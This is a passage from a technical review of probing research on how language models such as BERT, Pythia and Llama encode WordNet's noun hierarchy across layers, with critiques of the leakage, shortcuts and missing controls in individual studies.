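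The separation makes it unlikely that the WordNet score at layer 6 is a by-product of grammar. It also means that BERT can represent grammar without losing the WordNet tree. Word order, too, seems to contribute little to the score. At layer 6, WordNet distance and distance in the sentence shared 19 directions, fewer than the roughly 33 expected by chance.

Limisiewicz and Mareček claim only that the shapes of these two trees occupy different directions in BERT, not that its lexical and grammatical information are unrelated. They expect that other annotation schemes might produce an overlap.

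### Weak points of the measurement

Every word pair in the study comes from a single sentence. Cao and colleagues object that related words often appear in different sentences, with different grammar and context, and that co-occurrence may have given the probe a shortcut. Also, if all the hidden states in a sentence share a component that reflects its topic or style, that component cancels out in h_i − h_j. It would not cancel for words from different sentences, and it could make two nouns seem far apart even if they are close in WordNet. A score of 0.80 within sentences is therefore not enough to conclude that BERT arranges its vocabulary as one consistent tree across texts.

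Lexical leakage may also have raised the scores, because the same common nouns appear in both the training and test sentences. The low scores on random trees do not rule this out if those trees gave a word such as "dog" a new position in every sentence.

It is also unclear which synset the authors used for each noun, because looking up a word by dictionary form and part of speech may not identify a single sense. Cao and colleagues point out that the paper does not make clear whether the target words had one sense or several. The paper also does not state what distance it assigns to pairs of verbs with no common root.

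None of this is a reason to think the order of the peaks is wrong, because the parse trees come from the same sentences. But leakage and wrong senses affect only the WordNet scores, and both would tend to move the WordNet peak towards the earlier layers.

### Multilingual BERT

A follow-up study, *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2021), probed the 12-layer multilingual BERT in nine languages, including English, French, Chinese, Arabic and Basque. It used up to 4,000 sentences per language and took the hypernym trees from wordnets in each language. WordNet information was easiest to read at layer 5 and parse trees at layer 7.

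The WordNet peak comes before the parse-tree peak, as in the 24-layer model, but the gap shrinks from 11 layers to two. The parse-tree peak drops from layer 17 to layer 7, while the WordNet peak moves only from layer 6 to layer 5, which changes its relative depth from about 0.25 to 0.42. This would fit the idea that placing a word in its class takes a roughly fixed number of layers, but two models are too few to establish that, particularly as they also differ in their training languages. The follow-up names only one best layer for each kind of structure and does not publish a curve for each language.

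At layer 5, the score for WordNet distance averaged 0.735 over the nine languages, ranging from 0.639 for Slovene to 0.841 for Spanish. The score for tree level averaged 0.845. The average scores did not fall when all the languages shared one scaling vector but each had its own rotation. When they shared the rotation too, the average fell by 0.030 for distance and by 0.079 for tree level, and the tree-level score for Arabic fell by 0.305. The tree thus has a similar form in all nine languages, but its directions are not exactly the same. The separation from grammar also reappeared at layer 7, where none of the 58 directions for WordNet distance was among the 142 for parse distance.

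The follow-up also suggests how much the scores depend on the choice of sentences. WordNet distance scored 0.898 on the validation sentences but only 0.756 on the test sentences for English, and 0.867 and 0.639 for Slovene. Parse distance scores differed by at most 0.02 between the two sets in any language. The standard deviation of 0.008 over repeated runs in the first study therefore greatly understates the uncertainty in the WordNet scores. If the gap between validation and test scores varied from layer to layer, the position of the peak would be uncertain too.

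### Later encoders

Nobody appears to have measured WordNet distances layer by layer in the later encoders RoBERTa, DeBERTa or ModernBERT. The encoder profile is therefore based on BERT alone, and on the work of two researchers.

There is more evidence for parse trees. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* applied distance probes to the smaller standard versions of BERT, DeBERTa and ModernBERT. The best layer was roughly two-thirds of the way through each model, close to the relative depth of the parse-tree peak in the 24-layer BERT. The position of the parse-tree peak therefore carries over to newer designs, but it is unknown whether the WordNet peak still comes before it.

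Studies of word relations in these models concentrate on the final layer. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) measured how closely a pair of linear maps could capture 40 relations in RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, had an error of 0 (a perfect fit), while dictionary-type relations, such as part and whole, averaged 0.81 in RoBERTa and 0.84 in ModernBERT. Dictionary-type relations often link one word to many others, as hypernymy does, and such patterns were harder to fit. The high error may therefore be due as much to this pattern as to the models.

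Cao and colleagues test relations closer to the WordNet tree and avoid several weaknesses of the BERT study. They used nouns with hand-assigned senses, took no pairs from the same sentence, and never split the forms of a word between the training and test sets. Their probe classifies a pair of nouns as having one of six relations or none. They score it from 0 to 1 and subtract the score of a probe trained on random vectors. On the final layer of the 28-layer ModernBERT, the resulting score for hypernymy was 0.23, compared with 0.12 for fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context.

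These figures suggest that little of the tree is easy to read from ModernBERT's final layer under strict conditions. They are on a different scale from BERT's correlations, so they cannot show that ModernBERT represents the tree less well. The same probe, trained only on direct parents, also became worse at recognising ancestors as their distance grew from two links to nine, which counts against the idea of a single regular tree.

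Cao and colleagues also tested other layers, but averaged them in four bands. In a 28-layer model each band covers seven layers, so a peak a quarter of the way up, as in BERT, would fall on the border between the lowest two bands.

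## Distance probes on Pythia and Llama models of increasing size

The WordNet distance profile for decoders comes from Orhan and colleagues, who asked whether speech sounds, word meanings and grammar become readable during a network's training in the order in which children learn them. To compare the three, they trained the same kind of distance probe on vowels, WordNet nouns and parse trees.

Besides the Pythia and Llama 2 models, they probed wav2vec 2.0, a family of speech models that learn to fill in masked stretches of sound. They gave these models each noun as synthesised speech. To compare text and speech on the same words, they kept only nouns that occur in LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. The remaining 35,352 nouns cover a little over two-fifths of WordNet's noun synsets.

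### The shape of the profile

The scores rise and then fall with depth in the three trained models whose curves the paper shows. They peak at about 0.10 in a speech model, 0.29 in Pythia 1.4B and 0.41 in Llama 2 13B.

The paper shows the curves only as plots and does not give the best layer or the score at the first layer. It does report that the WordNet and parse-tree scores are both above 80% of their maximum in 34 layers of Llama 2 13B. The layer axis of one plot for these layers runs from 6 to 39, which is 34 layers. The WordNet score had therefore reached at least 0.33 (80% of its maximum) by layer 6, at a relative depth of 0.15, and stayed above that value through layer 39, which is the last layer if numbering starts at 0 and the second to last if it starts at 1.

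The inverted U in Llama 2 13B is thus a short climb followed by a long plateau, with at most a small fall before the very end. The climb may be over before layer 6, since a layer could also miss the cutoff because of its parse-tree score. The plateau fits the idea that the early layers place a noun in the tree. It fits less well with the idea that the late layers discard the noun's class to make room for the next-token prediction, because at least four-fifths of the score remains almost to the output.

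Orhan and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Pythia 1.4B using a probe restricted to two dimensions. The plot placed the large groups of mammals sensibly but lost the smaller groups and the exact links. They also plotted layer 18 of Llama 2 13B, where the raw hidden states form many small clusters with only a rough division into large categories, but form continuous clusters that follow the tree after the 200-dimensional mapping. Most of the distance between two raw hidden states therefore reflects something other than WordNet.

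### What could produce the early rise

Merging a noun's tokens is simpler than working out its class, and either could raise the score. To separate their effects, we would need to know how nouns with several tokens were represented, how much of the score comes from shared strings, and what an untrained text model would score.

The paper does not explain how the researchers reduced the hidden states of a multi-token noun, such as "hunting dog", to one vector. They averaged the hidden states of each word's tokens in a different analysis, which ran Llama 2 on a podcast transcript, so they may have done the same with the nouns. If they used the last token instead, the profile would start lower and rise as attention brought in the earlier tokens, even if the model did nothing else with them. The effect would be smaller for compounds, since their last word usually names the broader class, as "dog"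 does in "hunting dog".

Nouns that are close in WordNet often share strings, such as compounds containing "dog", inflammations ending in "-itis" and sciences ending in "-ology". If each noun's tokens are averaged, these overlaps would raise the score from the embeddings onwards and make the rise across layers look smaller than it is. If only the last token is used, some overlaps would add to the rise. For example, "sea bass" and "sea trout" are both fish, but their last tokens would have "sea" in common only after attention had carried it over from the first word.

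The paper checks for this kind of shortcut only in speech models. A large wav2vec model trained on French scored 0.126 on the English nouns, higher than Pythia 70M's 0.118. The form of the words, perhaps along with vocabulary that French and English share, could therefore account for the smallest Pythia's whole score and part of the larger models' scores.

In the speech models, too, a control can change which layers seem most informative. Orhan and colleagues tested how well nouns could be sorted into 187 large WordNet categories by their nearest neighbours. A model trained on English speech did better than a control trained on environmental sounds in 167 of the categories. Its advantage grew through the layers and was largest at layer 10 of 12, so what it had learned from English was easiest to detect near the output. In a text model, too, the part of the score that reflects meaning could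 peak later than the score as a whole.

The study lacks a useful control, an untrained text model. Random attention also mixes tokens, so an untrained model would carry some trace of "sea" to "bass" in its first layer, and its score might rise early without any learning. This control would be easy to add because Pythia's developers have published a copy of each model from before training.

### Best scores by model size

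The table gives the best score of each text model at any layer. A hidden state's length is the count of numbers in it.

| Model | Layers | Length of hidden state | Best WordNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 0.118 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.166 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.22 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.42 |
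| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 0.415 |

Within Pythia, the score rises by about 0.04 each time the number of parameters doubles. All five models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the increase must come from the models themselves or from how well the probe suits them. The number of layers alone does not explain it, because Pythia 1B scores higher than Pythia 410M with eight fewer layers and hidden states twice as long.

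Longer hidden states can hold more information, but they also give the probe more adjustable entries. A map to 200 dimensions has 102,400 entries for Pythia 70M and 409,600 for Pythia 1B. Two observations suggest that the larger probe is not the main reason WordNet scores rise with model size. The score still rises between Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B, whose hidden states have the same length. Parse-tree scores also come from probes that grow with the hidden state, but they level off early, reaching 0.81 in Pythia 1.4B and 0.82 in Llama 2 13B.

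Larger models may score higher simply because they have learned more of the nouns. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They trained linear maps from the hidden states of a term to those of its parent in two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models, and compared the models only on pairs that all four could answer correctly. The smaller model of each family was at least as accurate as the larger one in all five subject areas. For living things, the 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.90 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.75. Size therefore does not seem to make a hierarchy easier to read when the models' knowledge is equal. However, this test differs from tree distance, and Orhan and colleagues do not report separate scores for common and rare nouns, which would test the explanation directly.

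The increase from 0.29 for Pythia 1.4B to 0.42 for Llama 2 7B doesn't isolate the effect of size, because more than size changes between the two models. Llama 2 7B has five times as many parameters, but it was also trained on different text, Meta's internal corpus instead of the public Pile collection, and on more of it, about 2 trillion tokens instead of about 300 billion. The two families also split words into different tokens, and the Llama probes were trained with a learning rate 20 times as high.

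Orhan and colleagues describe the scores as reaching a plateau with Llama 2 7B. However, extending Pythia's trend gives scores of 0.38 at 7 billion parameters and 0.42 at 13 billion. The 7B Llama model is slightly above this trend and the 13B model is on it. The plateau consists of only these two models, whose scores differ by 0.005 and have no error bars, so it could easily be the result of the 7B model scoring high by chance.

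Even if the plateau is real, it may come from the test's ambiguous nouns and uneven WordNet links rather than from the models. The 200-dimension limit could also begin to matter in larger models.

The evidence so far is that the peak gets higher as models grow, but it doesn't show whether the peak's position changes. The paper gives layer curves for only one Pythia and one Llama 2 model, which differ in much more than size, and reports only the best scores for the rest. If the climb always took about six layers, it would end at a relative depth of 0.25 in Pythia 1.4B but at the output in Pythia 70M, leaving no room for a plateau. If it took the same fraction of the layers in every model, it would end within the first two layers of Pythia 70M. The Pythia models are well suited to testing this because they share the same training data.

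### The effect of training

Orhan and colleagues also probed copies of Pythia 1B saved at different points in its training to find out when the tree becomes readable. The score rose gradually as the model was trained on more text. A speech model's score rose faster at first and then levelled off, but the paper reports no levelling off for Pythia. Pythia 1B might therefore have scored higher with more text, and longer training could explain part of Llama 2's lead. The training curve gives only one score per saved copy, so it does not show whether the peak moves to other layers during training.

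The paper also tested a prediction from the theory of simple linear networks that broad categories should appear before narrow ones, and found no such order. For example, the model did not separate primates from rodents before it separated dogs from cats. The test seems to have used a speech model, where nouns cluster largely by sound, so it is weak evidence about text.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on training in *Latent Taxonomies*. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a small tree, where entities on the same branch share properties. They then continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about these entities. One entity also had a property that never appeared with its closest relative. If the model assigned this property to the relative with a higher probability than properties from other branches,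 it had generalised along the tree.

This generalisation was stronger in models trained on more ordinary text before the experiment, which is a further reason to suspect that Llama 2 gained from its longer training. Among models trained on the same amount of data, however, larger ones generalised less, and Pythia 70M generalised more than any larger Pythia. Sobotka and colleagues found that larger models memorised single facts faster, and suggest that this makes them rely less on categories.

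The apparent conflict with the distance-probe results in Pythia may come from the words tested. This experiment measured predictions about eight invented words that occurred in every batch of training text for 5,000 steps. The distance probes tested tens of thousands of real nouns, many of them rare, and a larger model can do better on these by learning more of them. The two results are compatible if size helps a model learn more words but does not by itself make it sort new ones into a tree. Sobotka and colleagues also recovered the invented tree from the hidden states, perfectly in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but they tested only the eighth of 16 layers, chosen in advance, so their study does not show how recovery varies across layers.

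### Recovering links instead of distances

Because exact distances may be too much to ask of a model, Orhan and colleagues trained a second linear probe, which they call contrastive. It only has to place nouns that share a WordNet link closer together than nouns that do not. For each noun i, training minimises

−log [ (sum over linked nouns j of exp(−d²(i, j))) / (sum over unlinked nouns k of exp(−d²(i, k))) ]

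where d² is the squared distance after mapping. Suppose that "canine", which has a link to "dog", is at a squared distance of 1 from it, while the unlinked nouns "cat" and "oak" are at 2 and 4. The loss for "dog" is then −0.87. Moving "cat" from 2 to 3 lowers it to −1.69, but moving "oak" all the way from 4 to 9 only lowers it to −1.00. The probe thus concentrates on the wrong neighbours that are nearest and largely ignores how far away the distant branches are.

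The matching score also covers only neighbours. It is the average rank of a noun's linked nouns when all other nouns are sorted by their distance from it, so lower is better. The contrastive probe did better than the distance probe on this measure but worse on correlations. Both improved with model size and with training, so the results for size do not depend on the choice to count links.

With the contrastive probe, the links were easiest to recover in the middle to late layers. This is later than the distance score for Llama 2 13B might suggest, since that score was already close to its maximum by layer 6. One explanation is that separating broad classes is enough to produce a good correlation, whereas finding a noun's direct hypernym among thousands of candidates requires much finer detail. The model may compute a noun's broad class in its first layers and the detail in later ones. This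 explanation was not tested, but comparing the two probes' scores at each layer, using only small branches, would help to settle it.

### Comparison with BERT

The WordNet scores for BERT are about twice as high as those for Llama 2 13B. The parse-tree scores, on the other hand, are almost the same:

| | BERT | Pythia 1.4B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 24 | 40 |
| Best WordNet distance score | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
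| Best parse-tree distance score | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Where the WordNet score is high | peak at layer 6 | not stated | above 80% of the maximum by layer 6 |

The parse-tree scores are more comparable because both studies measured distances within sentences from the same corpus, the English Web Treebank. If BERT's hidden states were generally much easier to read than the decoders', its advantage should have appeared on parse trees too. The large gap on WordNet is therefore more likely to come from differences in how the two studies tested it.

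Several of these differences favour BERT, whose nouns had sentences around them and could occur in both the training and test data. BERT's correlation also covers only pairs within a sentence. A sentence with three nouns has just three pairs, which would be in the right order by chance one time in six. The decoders' correlation covers the whole graph, so their 0.41 could capture more of the tree than BERT's 0.80. Comparing the designs properly would require running BERT on the decoders' nouns, or the decoders on BERT's sentences.

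Comparing the layers where scores are high is safer. The WordNet tree is easy to read by layer 6 in both the 24-layer BERT and the 40-layer Llama 2, and the 12-layer multilingual BERT peaks at layer 5. This would fit scores that rise over a similar number of layers whatever the model's size or design. But the layers for the two BERT models are peaks, while the layer for Llama 2 is based on an 80% threshold, which it could have reached well before layer 6. The agreement may therefore be a coincidence.

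Both studies also tested whether WordNet and grammar use the same directions in the hidden states. For Llama 2 13B, Orhan and colleagues measured the overlap between the 200 directions of each probe on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). The overlap was between 0.038 and 0.042 at all 34 high-scoring layers. Two sets of 200 directions picked at random from 5,120 would overlap by 200/5,120, or 0.039, on average, so the overlap in Llama 2 is at chance level. BERT's overlap was clearly below chance near its peaks.

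This may come from a difference between the two methods. The BERT probe dropped unneeded directions, while the measure for Llama 2 counts all 200 directions equally, including any the probe hardly uses. Either way, the early WordNet score is unlikely to be a by-product of grammar.

The tree also seems to be spread widely across the hidden state in Llama 2. The grammar probe's mapped vectors explained more than 60% of the variation in 36 single entries of the hidden state at layer 15, but the WordNet probe's vectors did not explain a large share of the variation in any entry. This agrees with the BERT results, where deleting half of the WordNet directions lowered the score only moderately.

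### Newer decoders

A short search of papers since mid-2024 found no WordNet distance profiles for GPT-2, Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen, so the decoder profile still comes from one study. The closest result for newer models is in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025), which compared WordNet with the unembedding vectors of seven language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.43, similar to the best scores for Llama 2, but this comparison used no trained distance probe and did not test hidden states.

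Distance profiles exist for newer models, but for a different kind of tree. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models a small binary tree in the prompt, with random numbers as labels, and asked for the path from one label to another. They probed the hidden states of the labels in the answer. Unlike the WordNet studies, they first reduced the hidden states to ten dimensions and did not square the mapped distance.

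In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen, the distances were easiest to read at around layers 25 to 35 of 48. The best layers in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions were also in the middle to late part of the network. This peak probably comes later than the climb in Llama 2 because the model's training provides no information about the tree, so the model has to work it out from the prompt.

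In this study, the effect of size depended on whether the models could do the task. From the smallest reasoning model to the largest, the share of correct paths rose from 23% to 89%, and the mean squared error of the best distance probe fell from 1.23 to 0.40. Dawes and colleagues also tested three ordinary chat models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. Each solved less than a fifth of the problems, and the error of their best probes stayed between 1.25 and 1.34.

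## Tests of single parent-child pairs: classifiers and interventions

A distance probe can score well just by separating broad classes. A narrower test checks whether the hidden states of two words, such as "trout" and "fish", show that the second is a hypernym of the first. Some researchers train a classifier on both hidden states. Others fit a linear map from a child's hidden state to its parent's and check whether it predicts the right parent. Unlike a distance, both results depend on the order of the two words. Researchers can also use the directions they find to edit a hidden state and check whether the model then outputs a different parent.

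### How much familiar words help

In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) measured how far lexical leakage can inflate a classifier's score. They took nouns from nine WordNet categories: birds, insects, fish, vehicles, tools, buildings, trees, flowers and vegetables. They put each noun and each hypernym in a sentence from Wikipedia and gave BERT's vectors for the two words to a small neural network. Half of the pairs were correct. In the other half, the hypernym was wrong but came from the same broad group as the right one, so "trout" might appear with "bird" but not with "vehicle".

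The network was right 92.8% of the time when the test hypernyms had also occurred in training and only the hyponyms were new. When both words were new, it was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cao and colleagues mistakenly cite the higher figure as the result for new hypernyms. A network that saw only the hypernym did no better than guessing, so the full network must have used the hyponym too. It seems to have learned what BERT's vectors for kinds of fish have in common, but not the relation between "trout" and "fish" that also holds between "car" and "vehicle", which it would need for a new hypernym.

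The data contained only nine hypernyms, though, so the network could learn from eight at most. Its failure on new hypernyms is therefore weak evidence that BERT has no general pattern for hypernymy. The result is more useful for interpreting other scores. Orhan and colleagues tested their distance probes on new nouns from familiar categories, which resembles the easier condition here. Their scores show that a model groups nouns by class, but not that the step from child to parent is similar across the tree.

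Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, ran a larger test on nine models. They took words from WordNet's definitions, where annotators had marked the intended senses. Their classifier had to accept direct hypernyms and more distant ancestors, and reject unrelated pairs and correct pairs in reverse order. They report its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted pairs that were correct with the share of correct pairs that were accepted. The score was 0.82 for the 24-layer BERT and 0.80 for the largest GPT-2. It was 0.77 for word2vec, which has no transformer layers, so most of this performance doesn't require them.

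It is unclear whether the test words also appeared in training. General terms such as "animal" are ancestors of so many nouns that they probably appeared in both, which would make these scores more comparable to the 92.8% condition than to the 58.5% one. Scores also varied widely between branches. BERT scored 0.79 on animals but only 0.48 on taxonomic groups, which include the names of genera and families. When Aspillaga and colleagues used the classifier's answers to rebuild a small tree of 46 synsets, the result for BERT was about 49 edits away from the real tree.

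Aspillaga and colleagues also report that linear probes like Hewitt and Manning's did not recover the WordNet structure, and conclude that the models store it non-linearly. Although this seems to conflict with the high scores Limisiewicz and Mareček got from a linear probe on BERT, both results could be right. Limisiewicz and Mareček took each word pair from a single sentence, while Aspillaga and colleagues compared words from different definitions.

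### A shortcut through generality

Because hypernymy is transitive, a model that links "humanoid" to "automaton" and "automaton" to "artifact" should also link "humanoid" to "artifact". Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested this on the final layer of the 12-layer BERT. They concatenated the vectors of the two words in each pair and gave the pair the label of the nearest training pair. This labeled 72.6% of the pairs correctly. It predicted the link from the first word of a chain to the last in 66.2% of all chains, and in 82.4% of the chains where it had predicted both shorter links. Lin and Ng conclude that BERT's predictions do not fully obey transitivity.

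However, a classifier could do well on this test without any representation of hypernymy. The second word was always the more general one in the correct pairs, but only about half the time in the incorrect pairs, which joined words from different branches. A classifier using only which word was more general would therefore accept every correct pair and reject about half of the incorrect ones, scoring about 75%. This shortcut is realistic because tree level is easier to read from BERT than tree distance. It would also explain the 82.4%. If "artifact" looks more general than "automaton", and "automaton" more general than "humanoid", then the gap between "artifact" and "humanoid" is larger still, and no reasoning about classes is necessary.

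### A stricter classifier

Cao and colleagues designed their test to block most of these shortcuts. They kept all forms of a word on one side of the split, left out pairs from the same sentence, and never included both a pair and its reverse. They also trained only on direct parents, so the probe could not learn about distant ancestors from examples. Their nouns came from SemCor, a collection of articles with hand-assigned word senses, which yielded 3,571 pairs of synsets linked by hypernymy and about 770,000 pairs of noun occurrences.

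Their probe is bilinear, which solves a problem with simpler linear classifiers. A linear classifier that receives two vectors side by side can only add a score s for the first word to a score t for the second. But

[s(trout) + t(fish)] + [s(car) + t(vehicle)] = [s(trout) + t(vehicle)] + [s(car) + t(fish)]

The two correct pairs always have the same total as the two incorrect ones, so the classifier cannot put both correct pairs above both incorrect ones. Ravichander and Aspillaga avoided this with non-linear networks, at the price of giving the probe more freedom to learn the task by itself. The bilinear probe computes

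z_r = e_wᵀ W_r e_v

where e_w and e_v are the hidden states of the two words and W_r is a matrix that the probe learns for relation r. Each coordinate of one word can now interact with each coordinate of the other. As a small invented example, let "trout" and "fish" both be (1, 0), let "car" and "vehicle" both be (0, 1), and let W_r be the identity matrix. The correct pairs then score 1 and the incorrect ones 0. The probe has a separate matrix for each of six relations and for "unrelated", and it answers with the one that scores highest.

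The table gives the results for the final layer of three models and for fastText, the fixed word vectors. LLaDA is a diffusion model. It generates text by filling in masked tokens and, like an encoder, uses the words on both sides of each one. Each score is an F1 score or a proportion, minus the score of a probe trained on random vectors.

| | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
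| Recognises direct hypernyms | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Right in both directions | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Recognises ancestors 2 to 9 links away | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Before the subtraction, Llama scored 0.49 on direct hypernyms. The random vectors reached 0.24, because hypernym pairs made up more than a quarter of the examples and a probe can raise its score by guessing a common answer. About half of Llama's score therefore did not depend on the model. The second row covers pairs that the probe labelled "hypernym" in one order and "hyponym" in the other. For Llama this happened in only a quarter of the cases before subtraction, so the probe often detected a relation without identifying which word was more general.

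Llama is ahead in every row, but it has about 20 times as many parameters as ModernBERT and was trained on different texts, so this does not show that decoders represent hypernymy better than encoders. The result shows that some information about direct hypernyms remains in the last layer of a decoder, which agrees with the broad plateau that Orhan and colleagues found in Llama 2 13B.

### The word and its context

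Cao and colleagues also asked whether a probe recognises hypernyms from the words themselves or from the sentences around them. They first hid the word, replacing it with a mask in ModernBERT and LLaDA and using the hidden state of the token before it in Llama. They then removed the context by making each token attend either only to itself or equally to every token available to it. They trained a new probe for each version.

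Hiding the word lowered Llama's hypernymy score by 0.17 on average, while removing the context lowered it by 0.06. In the other two models, the context mattered more. Removing it lowered ModernBERT's score by 0.15 and LLaDA's by 0.17, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 for hiding the word. For distant ancestors, the word mattered more in all three models, and removing the context raised Llama's score by 0.07. Context may help less with distant ancestors because "gym" and its parent "building" occur in similar sentences, whereas "gym" and its distant ancestor "object" do not.

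An encoder can often use the words on both sides of a mask to guess what kind of noun is missing, so ModernBERT loses less information than Llama when the word is hidden. This is a simpler explanation for the difference between the designs than a different way of storing meaning.

Even so, the result helps in comparing the layer profiles. If a decoder relies mostly on the word itself, Orhan and colleagues lost little by testing Pythia and Llama 2 on nouns without sentences. The same test would lose more with an encoder such as BERT.

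### A linear map between child and parent

The maps that Sakata and colleagues fitted to the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models approximate what the model itself does between two layers. They write the child's hidden state at an earlier layer as s and the parent's at a later layer as o, and look for a matrix W and a vector b such that

o ≈ W s + b

They obtain W by measuring how small changes in s alter o, averaged over eight examples. The map then runs backwards. For each parent c, they compute

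v_c = the average of W⁺(o − b), scaled to length 1

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions. The result is a direction in the space of the children. To find the parent of a new word, they take the dot product of its hidden state with each v_c and choose the largest. Since the direction for "Asia" comes from the hidden state of "Asia" itself, the method also works for parents that were not in training.

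Sakata and colleagues used this to test whole branches left out of the map's training data. In the geographical data, for example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. On pairs that all four models could already answer, accuracy ranged from 53% for research topics in Llama 3.1 8B to 98% for organisations in Qwen3 8B. The top of this range is much higher than BERT's 58.5% on new hypernyms, but the task was easier. The map chose among candidate parents instead of judging single pairs, the prompt began with five solved examples, and the researchers kept only pairs that the model could already answer. They also did not use WordNet's tree as it stands. The biological data follow the Linnaean classification, and the geographical links mean "part of" rather than "is a".

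The scores were highest when W⁺ kept about 150 to 250 directions, out of 3,072 to 5,120 in the hidden state. This is close to the 263 that Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe kept for BERT, although the methods differ. Sakata and colleagues found that different subject areas used partly different directions, although the points formed similar shapes within them. A distance probe for all nouns has to find one map for all these areas, which may be one reason it needs many dimensions and still fits poorly.

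### Which layers carry the relation

Tests of single pairs point to different layers, which is evidence against a model classifying nouns at one particular stage. Aspillaga and colleagues found the following best layers for five transformer families in two sizes each. RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT are successors of BERT.

| | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10 of 12 | 14 of 24 |
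| RoBERTa | 5 of 12 | 13 of 24 |
| XLNet | 4 of 12 | 6 of 24 |
| ALBERT | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-2 | 6 of 12 | 13 of 48 |

They describe a pattern that depends on the model's design, not its size. BERT and RoBERTa hold the information in their upper layers, XLNet and ALBERT in their first layers, and GPT-2 in all its layers. The highest-scoring layers fit this pattern only loosely, since the smaller RoBERTa peaks before the middle and the smaller ALBERT at the very end. Each score also has an uncertainty of about 0.01, which is enough to shift the best layer a long way when scores differ little between layers.

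The 24-layer BERT does best at layer 14 here, but at layer 6 for tree distance. Attention may need more layers to determine the sense of each word in its definition, or the test of direction may depend on information that appears in later layers. Explaining this one difference is risky because the other models vary.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied the layers of three decoders: Pythia 70M with 6 layers, GPT-2 with 12 and Llama 3.1 8B with 32. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four WordNet relations and 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into three short sentences such as "A and B are connected". At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the relation. No word appeared in both the training and test sets.

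| | Hypernymy, average over layers | Hypernymy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Guessing would give 0.20. The relative depth of the best layer varied by model and relation, with wide error bars. Those error bars may still be too narrow, because each test pair counts three times, once for each sentence. If the classifier treats the three versions alike, the true intervals are about 1.7 times as wide. Diera and Scherp conclude that no model has a single layer for semantic relations and that the information is spread over the middle layers.

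The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Their evidence for the middle layers is largely the centre of mass, an average of the layer numbers weighted by accuracy:

centre of mass = (sum over layers of ℓ × a_ℓ) / (sum over layers of a_ℓ)

Here a_ℓ is the accuracy at layer ℓ, and dividing by the number of the last layer scales the result to between 0 and 1. The values were all close to 0.5, but a flat profile also gives 0.5, and the measure changes little when accuracy differs between layers. If accuracy were 0.60 throughout the first half of a model and 0.72 throughout the second, the centre of mass would be only 0.52.

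These results are compatible with the inverted U in Orhan and colleagues' distance scores, though they look different, because a curve with a long plateau, like the one for Llama 2 13B, also has an unstable best layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer is 0.09 above the average, so the profile is not entirely flat. In the two smaller models the gap is 0.04, and chance could explain most of it.

The test's design would also make differences between layers look smaller. Diera and Scherp averaged the hidden states of all tokens in the sentence, including "and" and "connected", so their vectors mix two nouns with words that have no place in the noun tree. A third of the pairs were verbs or adjectives. The classifier had to tell hypernyms from synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words, and a word's exact position in the tree helps little with that. Results on this task could therefore stay flat across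 layers even if the same model's placement of single nouns clearly improved.

Sakata and colleagues took the child's hidden state from layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 20 of 36 in Qwen3 8B and 25 of 40 in Qwen3 14B. The layer number is the same in both Llama models, as would be expected if classification took a fixed number of layers, but in Qwen3 the larger model's layer is later, even as a fraction of the model's depth. They chose the layers that maximised the average of accuracy and intervention success, so these are not necessarily the layers where the parent is easiest to read.

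### What can be read and what affects the answer

BERT's answers give a first reason to doubt that a model uses everything a probe can read. Ravichander and colleagues gave BERT sentences to complete, such as "A robin is a ...", and compared the probabilities of the nine category names. The right name ranked first for 67.5% of the nouns in the singular, 44.1% in the plural, and only 36.6% in both. For example, BERT ranked "vehicle" first for "a car" but "trees" first for "cars". It was right for 78.3% of the pairs that Wikipedia contains in the form "X is a Y". Its answers thus depended heavily on familiar wording, even though a classifier could sort new nouns into the same categories with over 90% accuracy.

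An intervention tests the connection more directly. Sakata and colleagues changed a child's hidden state h by subtracting the direction of its real parent and adding that of another:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

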